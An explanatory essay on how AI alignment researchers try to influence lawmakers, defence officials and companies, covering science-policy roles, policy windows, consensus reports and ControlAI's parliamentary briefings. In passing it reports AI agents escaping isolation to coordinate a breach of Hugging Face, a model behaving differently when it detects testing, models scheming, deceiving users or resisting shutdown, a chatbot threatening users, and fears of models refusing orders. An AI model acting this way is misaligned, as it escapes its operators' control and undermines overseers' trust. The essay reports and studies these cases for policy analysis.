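# How technical AI researchers try to influence policymakers, defence officials and industry

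## Who is trying to persuade whom, and how technical advice enters policy

Alignment researchers do technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend and remain under human control. Many of them think that research alone will not keep advanced AI safe. Someone also has to require tests before a model's release, pay for the research, or hold back a system that fails, and mostly legislators, defence officials and company executives have the power to do these things. So researchers brief them, testify, sign letters, help draft bills and sometimes take jobs alongside them. The researchers disagree a good deal about which of these they should do.

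An AI researcher's main worry might be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In one week, she might meet three people for whom preventing this is not the main job: a congressional staffer who has dozens of other issues to follow, a defence official who needs a system that works in combat, and an executive whose closest competitor is about to release a new model.

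### What the listeners can decide, and what they want

Staffers gather information, draft text and advise a legislator or committee on positions. *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, by Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues, draws on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staffers. It describes the aides in a House member's own office as mostly policy generalists with social-science backgrounds, while committee aides often have technical training and know one subject deeply. Members and aides are all short of time. According to the guide, a House member who spent 40 hours a week meeting constituents for 15 minutes each would need more than 80 years to meet everyone in the district.

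AI alone raises more issues than one congressional office can follow. AP reported that at a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and energy use and the climate. One asked how a district could attract AI firms. Congress was also debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and the budget of the Department of Homeland Security.

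Representatives face voters every two years and senators every six, and Suhay and colleagues add party loyalty, career advancement and donors to the influences on their decisions. Scientific findings are one influence among these. The staffer therefore needs the researcher to provide a reason why constituents should care, some idea of the cost, and a specific request. If a researcher explains that advanced AI may escape human control but makes no request, the staffer has nothing to act on. The request can be small. The guide lists sixteen things an official can do besides introducing a bill, including writing to the head of an agency, asking a witness a question and requesting a line in a spending bill.

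Defence officials decide which systems to buy, on what terms, after which tests, and where to field them. Their careers depend on equipment that works when a unit needs it and on staying ahead of adversaries. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, came closest to these concerns at the April roundtable. He feared that a model might deny US forces a lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion of its own. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use involves a similar issue. McGuire's case is closer to loss of control than it looks, since in both the system does something other than what its operators ordered. Officials would probably listen to a researcher who could show how often a model departs from orders under battlefield conditions, and how an operator would notice and correct it. But the officials may simply want fewer refusals, while the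 researcher may want the system kept out of the field.

An executive at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can delay a release or stop a training run tomorrow, which policymakers and defence officials cannot. But investors and customers reward the executive for staying ahead. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a company's own statement of the precautions it will take as its models grow more capable. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to the current version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the company cited collective action problems, in which a developer that stops alone bears the cost while its rivals carry on. The paper also reviews Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing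 gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own rules. An executive who agrees with a researcher about the danger still faces these pressures. It would help more to hear that a precaution takes little time, or that competitors will have to take it too.

### Four roles for an expert

Researchers also differ in whether they bring policymakers a measurement, an answer, a list of options or a demand. Roger Pielke (2012), in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes four roles using the example of a visitor looking for dinner in your town. A pure scientist hands the visitor the government's dietary guidelines and takes no interest in the choice. An arbiter answers factual questions about the restaurants, an advocate steers the visitor to one of them, and an honest broker sets out the options in town. The roles apply to AI policy as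 follows.

| Role | What the expert does | An example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Shares findings without regard to any decision | Publishing an evaluation of what a new model can do |
| Science arbiter | Answers a decision-maker's questions, where scientific methods can answer them | Telling a committee whether a given model can break into a test network unaided |
| Issue advocate | Narrows the choice, often to one preferred outcome | Endorsing a bill |
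| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to officials | Listing the ways Congress could treat state AI laws, with the consequences of each |

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the developers of very large models, illustrates the last two rows. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that in July 2026 the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, quoted praise from nine organisations. On that bill, they were issue advocates. An honest broker would have laid out the choices on preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Congress could freeze state AI laws for some years, bar states from adding duties in certain areas, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or leave the states alone.

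In practice these roles overlap. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke doubts that the pure scientist exists outside brief moments, because research funding comes with expectations of relevance. Somebody who tests a model for hacking ability usually has a decision in mind. A small experiment on climate advice shows how few words separate two of the other roles, the arbiter and the advocate. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) prepared two versions of a Dutch text about paved gardens. The arbiter's version was a 331-word explanation, while the advocate's was 425 words long and added the phrase "As a scientist, I believe", an instruction to remove the tiles, and a statement that the author had removed his own, among other things. Both versions had the same title, a claim that removing the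 tiles is good for the climate, so even the arbiter's text leaned slightly towards advocacy.

Pielke warns against stealth advocacy, in which an expert hides a preference by posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. Experts on loss of control face a strong temptation to do this, because tests can answer so few of the questions that officials ask. At the April roundtable Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers that he did not think AI was going to kill us and that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. Atkinson's first remark is a forecast that no present method can settle, and his second is advocacy for spending. A witness can legitimately offer both, but a listener could easily take them for the same kind of statement. Suhay and colleagues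 advise experts to make clear which "hat" they are wearing, and to recommend policies as experts only if their expertise is in policy. That second rule would stop many alignment researchers from recommending legislation as experts. Pielke's own remedy is to use committees, which he thinks do arbitration and honest brokering better than individuals, since no one person knows everything relevant or lacks a point of view.

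### What makes advice usable

An official can ignore good advice from an honest expert. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that information influences decisions only when its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if the audience thinks it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and salient if it is relevant to a choice the audience faces at the time. It is legitimate if the audience believes that the people who produced it were unbiased and took account of the values and interests at stake. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so a report that a computer scientist finds credible can be worthless to a colonel.

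Advice needs a minimum of each quality, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific exercise, but its intended readers, the parties to a treaty on biodiversity, largely ignored it because it addressed questions other than the ones they had. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned the assessments because so few of their own scientists had taken part.

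The qualities can also conflict. Working closely with officials teaches scientists which questions matter, but may make them look politically compromised. Those who keep their distance look more independent but answer the wrong questions. In AI, researchers inside frontier developers know the newest models best, but officials have good reason to wonder whose interests they serve.

The evidence for the scheme comes from case studies, which in the first paper cover water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the better-known statement of the scheme, drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. Case studies are better at explaining why advice failed than at predicting whether the next briefing will work. AI also differs from fisheries in that a few private companies hold much of the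 expertise.

### The policy window

Relevance depends partly on timing, and the political scientist John Kingdon built his 1984 account of policymaking around it. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he described three separate streams and rejected the idea of a sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out solutions and politicians pick the best. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one problem to another, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists slowly revise proposals until others will accept them, testing whether they are feasible, affordable and tolerable to the public. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in public mood change what officials are willing to do. A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, and most windows close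 before anyone uses them.

Researchers therefore need a proposal ready before a crisis, because attention moves on faster than anyone can draft one. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a solution ready and attach it to a problem when the opportunity arises. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that they may be visible, like lobbyists, or hidden, like academics and analysts.

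The multiple streams account is popular but rather loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 that claimed in their abstracts to apply it and actually did. It is more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to forecast.

Interest in AI in Washington was bipartisan at first. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, ran forums on it with two Republican senators, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration has mostly opposed regulation since. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the administration acted without Congress, issuing an order that set up a task force to challenge state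 AI laws in court. It has also opposed fellow Republicans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how the White House criticised a Utah Republican's AI safety bill in February 2026. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

The problem stream changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Researchers who spoke to staffers about loss of control had until then relied mostly on laboratory results and arguments, but they could now cite an incident with a known victim and a responsible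 company. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios, and Reuters reported that OpenAI was itself calling for mandatory national rules. Kingdon thought that a dramatic event holds attention only if it confirms a worry people already have, and Crane's question in April suggests that some members already had this worry.

A proposal was also ready. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had a draft AI bill out by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The dates fit Kingdon's account, but they do not prove that the attack hastened the bill.

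The politics stream then shifted when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte. House members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

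It is uncertain whether this amounts to an open window. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic legislation, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The new majority is also ideologically mixed. In *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, Mesa (2026) counts at least five incoming members backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, alongside moderates from states that Trump carried.

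It is also hard to tell what voters wanted. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. In AP's poll, more voters called corruption and the cost of living "crucial" than called AI data centres crucial. The questions differ, and neither measures concern about loss of control separately, so a researcher who tells a staffer that voters have demanded action on it is claiming too much. Attention has already begun to shift. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the sale of AI chips to China gave the same Congress a competing subject to investigate.

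The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law. The European Union has had a binding AI Act since 2024, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law of July 2026 put off its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

### Five views and three disputes

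Researchers hold roughly five views on how to influence policymakers, defence officials and industry. Some think they should supply evidence and leave the campaigning to others. Some would state the danger plainly and ask for action, as a number of researchers did in public warnings in September 2026. Others would start from what defence and security officials already want and help them get it safely. Others focus on the AI companies, whose decisions and lobbying shape policy. And some favour broad coalitions, in which groups with different aims, such as child safety or jobs, push for a shared demand.

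Much of the disagreement is about questions that could in principle be answered with evidence: whether briefings and messages change what lawmakers do, whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate, and whether advocacy provokes partisanship, organised opposition or a race to build the systems that worry the researchers.

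## The view that researchers should supply evidence and not campaign

Some researchers think they should measure what AI systems do, explain the results to any official who asks, and leave policy demands to other people. Their main argument is that officials with opposing aims can all use a good measurement. Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into a company's network without human help. A defence official will see both a weapon and a threat, a banking regulator will want to know which systems to patch, and a senator who dislikes regulation may still want the intelligence agencies to hear about it. These researchers argue that if the tester also demands a licensing law, the senator has a reason to distrust the test. Experiments on scientists' credibility have examined whether people react this way.

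Wymes (2026), in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, describes an afternoon when a team from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presented evidence to British parliamentarians and their staff in briefings of under five minutes each. The same evidence led some visitors to ask about national security and others about economic growth, infrastructure, skills or foreign partnerships. The team had spent months on a script, but few of the conversations followed it. This is one team's account, and it doesn't show whether any visitor later acted on the evidence. The team wasn't strictly neutral, since it also brought recommendations on how the UK could secure access to frontier AI.

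An adviser who wants nothing from officials should also keep access when governments change. The government institutes that test AI models are a fair check on this. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) were unsure in February 2025 whether the US AI Safety Institute would survive President Trump's cancellation of his predecessor's AI order. It survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began under a Conservative government in 2023 and survived the change to Labour, though it too dropped "Safety" from its name. It probably helped that both institutes test models and do not make law. But both also moved towards the new governments' priorities, so a researcher who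 keeps access this way may lose some say over what they work on.

### Testing models and lending staff

In a typical evaluation, a developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release and under a voluntary agreement. The testers pick a danger, such as help with a cyberattack, and turn it into tasks with a clear condition for success. They give the model tools and instructions meant to bring out its best performance, because a careless test would understate what a determined user could get from the model. Then they run the tasks many times, count the successes and compare the result with earlier models or with skilled people. The developer can use the findings to fix weaknesses before release, and officials get a figure that doesn't come from the company's staff.

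In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask testers to record with each result the version of the system, its environment, the task, how they drew out the system's abilities, and what counted as success. They also want testers to state the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. An official probably needs these assumptions most, since a model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a defended one.

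Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not think its evaluations could provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This is a bigger problem for research on loss of control than for most other work. Researchers testing hacking ability mainly need the model to try hard, but those testing whether it would resist correction need it to act as it would when nobody is watching. Researchers will often have to tell officials that nobody can answer their questions yet.

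Fellowships place people with technical knowledge in government offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service now do something similar for people who know about AI. An outside organisation usually pays the fellow, but the congressional office or agency interviews the candidates and chooses one. The fellow then spends about a year doing a staffer's work, such as preparing questions for a hearing, checking draft text, or telling colleagues which technical claims in a company's letter are wrong. Most aides in a House member's own office are generalists, so it helps a lot to have a specialist there when a technical question comes up.

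But fellows work for the official, so they may have to improve a bill they think foolish. Their work goes out under someone else's name, which makes it hard to tell what difference they make. They can also face suspicion because of who funds them, even if they are scrupulously neutral. Horizon's largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, and critics accused the foundation of buying influence in Washington.

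### Reports that recommend nothing

Few officials have time to read the research, so somebody has to summarise it for them. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and the first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent researchers in the field, chairs the report.

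More than 30 people draft the chapters, and outside specialists read the early versions. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers have full discretion over the text and adopt the comments they think appropriate. The report covers fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control, so officials with different worries can each find material on theirs.

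The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and the panel endorses no approach to regulation, leaving governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

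Bengio himself is more outspoken. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that countries have a rational interest in reaching an international agreement on AI, making clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. This is an example of Suhay and colleagues' advice about "hats", which works only if the listener notices the change of role.

Neutrality does not guarantee a government's support. The report makes no recommendations, but its published list of nominating countries includes China and not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The list may be incomplete, but if the United States was not a nominating country, the report failed to keep the support of the most important government.

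The Singapore Consensus is meant to do something narrower: get agreement on what safety researchers should study next. Its organisers drew on the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas, sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a meeting in Singapore, and revised it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries discussed it at the meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the final version came out in July. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as from government institutes and campaign groups such as ControlAI.

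Competitors could agree because the document mostly covers problems where they lose little by cooperating. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on aviation safety. On loss of control, the contributors asked for tests that still work when a model detects signs of testing, secure access for outside testers, clear red lines, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

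The text describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and puts research on AI policy outside its scope. It still contains some mild, open advocacy. The summary argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. One of its research priorities is a way to alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses regulatory thresholds, which assumes that somebody will set them.

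### From evidence to consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) separates three jobs that people often conflate. Researchers generate evidence when they test a model or study its effects. They synthesise it when they collect the results and work out what they show together, as the International AI Safety Report does. Experts form a consensus when they reach general agreement based on evidence accumulated over time. Bommasani thinks AI has plenty of evidence generation (though basic facts, such as what people use the models for, remain scarce), a little synthesis and no consensus formation.

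The gap causes practical problems for officials, who will get different answers depending on which experts they ask. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to run evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which evaluations those are. President Biden's order required developers to report test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers think such a threshold works if governments use it well, others want to combine it with closer measures of risk, and others think it is a poor guide to danger.

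Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to take this on. He suggests starting with small trials: a working group that meets through the year, a one-year track for papers that survey experts or reconcile conflicting results, and a debate in the main programme, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He thinks governments' AI summits are too political for the job. In 2023 Vice President Harris spoke at one about the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 Vice President Vance told another that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

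His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which works roughly like this:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau chooses the authors for their expertise, and also balances regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.
2. The authors join one of three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, or on ways to limit climate change.
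3. Each group meets repeatedly and looks for agreement through argument, without voting.
4. Where doubt remains, the authors use calibrated terms, which are ordinary words tied to fixed ranges of probability. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. They can also set out rival interpretations and record dissent.
5. Outside reviewers go through the drafts in several rounds.
6. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the findings.

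The IPCC describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Governments find it hard to disown a text after negotiating every line of it. The International AI Safety Report lacks that advantage because its writers have full control of the text. Even so, agreement among scientists did not keep climate policy out of party politics.

The procedure also suits some questions much better than others. Critics of the IPCC say that groups seeking consensus settle on central estimates and play down extreme outcomes. Bommasani accepts this, and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. That is a serious problem for anyone mainly concerned about loss of control. A NeurIPS working group could probably agree on how to run a hacking test, but it might never agree on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Officials could easily mistake its silence on that question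 for reassurance. Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC takes about five years to produce each assessment, while the team behind the International AI Safety Report found even one report a year too slow and published an update in October 2025.

Bommasani expects colleagues to object that policy is none of NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. His answer to the second objection is fairly convincing. Climate scientists also disagreed strongly at the start, and people who rank the risks differently can still agree that they need better measurements. He is less convincing when he argues that NeurIPS can manage its heavy dependence on funding from AI companies much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. A conflict over one paper involves a few people, who can step aside, but a large share of the conference's members have some stake in how governments regulate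 AI. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI since he wrote the paper, which may close part of the gap without NeurIPS.

### The argument for restraint

Another argument for this view is that campaigning can do harm, because rules written too early may be wrong and hard to undo. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order, for example, was based on the computing power used to train a model. But as Bengio and colleagues note in the International AI Safety Report, gains now come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power while they work out an answer. Biden's successor could cancel the executive order with a signature, but if Congress had put the threshold in a statute,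 fixing it would have required another statute.

Another reason for restraint applies even if every researcher is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who can each take some step alone. Even if most of them recognise that the step would be harmful, one person who doesn't can still take it, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

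Suppose ten research groups each discover how to make a model help with an attack, and each considers publishing the details to shock lawmakers into acting. Suppose also that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With N groups and a probability p of error for each, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

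The probability p depends on how bad the step is. In the paper's model, each group's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, and the group acts if its estimate is above zero. A slightly harmful step will therefore often look good to at least one group. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, the chance that at least one of four groups acts is about 50%.

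The 65% figure is too high for a close-knit field, because real research groups do not judge independently. They read the same papers, go to the same conferences and often share funders. If the ten groups were five pairs, and the two groups in each pair always agreed, the figure would fall to 41%. With two blocks of five it would be 19%, and if all ten always agreed it would be 10%, the same as for a single group.

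Correlation also makes voting, the obvious remedy, less effective. With ten independent groups, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten think alike, the chance is 10%, the same as for one group, so the vote achieves nothing. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that groups share their reasoning before anyone acts, defer to an existing institution, or act only when the benefit looks large and not merely positive.

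How well the argument applies to advocacy depends on the action. It applies well to publishing a dangerous method, because one group can do it alone and nobody can undo it. It applies poorly to endorsing a bill, since hundreds of legislators have to agree before anything happens. A reckless public statement is somewhere in between, because one group's exaggeration can damage the reputation of the rest. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which a project needs everyone's consent and one overcautious member can block it, so the argument doesn't support silence in general.

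History also poses a problem for this view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it, and many people are glad that he did. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that its principle might not have improved matters in the past, but suggests that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on the concession. The paper's arithmetic holds whether or not the principle would have helped in the past, but it doesn't show whether a particular field is too bold or too timid.

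### Whether high standards of evidence favour inaction

Casper and colleagues think it is a mistake to demand evidence before acting, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on disasters that have not yet happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Industry also pays for much of the research. They point out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

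They also quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and compare this with similar remarks about AI. The comparison shows that people can use a call for more evidence to delay action, but not that they are doing so now. By 1965 the evidence that smoking caused cancer was already strong and the industry was denying it, while the evidence on loss of control of AI is still thin.

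Casper and colleagues' better argument is about which rules need evidence first. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They counted nine of these fully in place in the European Union in February 2025 and one in the United States, its AI institute.

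Waiting can even reduce the supply of evidence. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products because the documents may turn up in court, so a cautious company has a reason not to create such records unless a law requires them. This is a problem for researchers who only want to supply evidence, because developers hold much of what they would need.

The paper passes over the costs too quickly. It calls the harm from unnecessary registration practically negligible without measuring it. It responds to the worry that process rules will lead to heavier ones by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer in principle, but it won't reassure a company that expects policymakers to be persuaded.

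The two sides are closer on policy than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and both want governments to know more about what developers are doing. They differ mainly over how much governments should commit to in the meantime. But asking for even a modest process rule is still advocacy. Researchers who hold strictly to the evidence-only view could tell a committee which tests they cannot run without access to a company's models, but they would have to leave it to someone else to ask for a law.

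California shows how that division of labour can work. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) then set out principles for him. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These are the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and campaign groups lobbied for both.

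## The view that researchers should state the danger plainly and ask for action

California's SB 53 needed people willing to ask for it, and some alignment researchers think they should be among those people. In their view, a researcher who believes that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone should tell officials so in those words, and then say what officials should do about it.

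Lawmakers cannot act on a danger that nobody has described to them, and a researcher who waits for their questions is little help if they don't know what to ask. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, reports much the same in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The parliamentarians were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist shutdown without any engineer having programmed them to.

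A softened message may also win support for the wrong policy. If a researcher who fears loss of control talks about terrorists instead, because terrorists are easier to explain, an official may back a bill that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists but does nothing about a model that acts on its own. Green-Lowe describes a bill with this gap that Mitt Romney and other senators produced in December 2024. It covered the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, but not AI systems whose aims conflict with people's. He doesn't claim that timid lobbying caused the gap, and sometimes only a narrow bill can pass.

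Officials also compare what they hear from campaigners. García Martínez warns that a campaigner who changes the message to please one party will lose people's trust, because the inconsistency will become obvious. The account of the danger should therefore stay the same for every audience, but the examples and remedies can vary. CAIP, for example, rewrote its model bill to rely more on private auditors because Republicans would like that better, and it ran panels for staffers on AI and music.

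### How a briefing works

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez, writing as leticiagarcia (2025), says in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. This was slow, and emailing strangers worked better than she expected. She kept writing to people who didn't reply, since an answer often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. Before each meeting she looked up the parliamentarian's role, party and past speeches.

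ControlAI usually sent two people to a briefing, which took about 45 minutes. Most of the parliamentarians had used a chatbot for small tasks and knew little else about AI. García Martínez opened with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called for action on the risk of extinction, and handed over the list of signatories. She did this because a stranger from a campaign group lacks the authority to claim alone that AI could cause human extinction. Parliamentarians then often wondered why the people building the technology were worried about it, and some suspected the executives of exaggerating to attract investors. She answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak publicly.

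She raised loss of control only after that. She said that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities line by line, and don't really understand how the result works. She would add an example, such as Apollo Research's experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and point out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She also brought newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She kept the arguments simple enough to repeat, because anyone who supported the campaign would have to explain why to constituents and colleagues.

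García Martínez asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement. It cites the extinction warning, says that superintelligent AI (AI much more capable than people) would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems. She also asked for the name of a colleague who might be interested. Because British politicians are polite to nearly everyone, she judged a meeting by what the parliamentarian did afterwards.

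### What ControlAI's figures can tell us

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held over 150 meetings, including 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the briefings, and only staff attended the rest. In the first phase of about 70 briefings, one in three parliamentarians supported the statement, although staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

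By February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters. The earliest were the hardest to recruit, because they had no colleagues to follow. Support then grew in proportion to the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters. After that, supporters began to introduce colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new supporter took less work to recruit. In December 2025 some MPs called in debates for a ban on superintelligence, and the House of Lords discussed the subject in two debates the following month.

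These figures come from an advocate and have no comparison group. People who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore every email, so the campaign could not expect a third of Parliament to sign. Nobody knows how many would have signed after reading a one-page letter, or the news. García Martínez herself also attributes the growing interest to AI tools producing sexualised fake images on a large scale and to visible improvements in the technology. Either might explain some of the faster growth after the campaign reached 40 to 50 supporters. Researchers have run controlled experiments on legislators, but a campaign can't run one while briefing everyone who agrees to meet.

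Dividing 100 supporters by 140 briefings also doesn't give a success rate, because some supporters must have signed late or without an introductory briefing from García Martínez. One in three of the first 70 would be about 23 people, and the next 70 briefings could not have produced all of the other 77 or more.

Signing also commits a supporter to little. Supporters endorsed binding regulation, but ControlAI now argues for prohibiting superintelligence, which they did not agree to by signing. Plain speaking is meant to avoid this kind of ambiguity. The campaign has probably changed what some parliamentarians say, but there is less evidence that it has changed what the government does, since ministers still listed no bill on the most advanced AI in September 2026.

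### Two attempts in Washington

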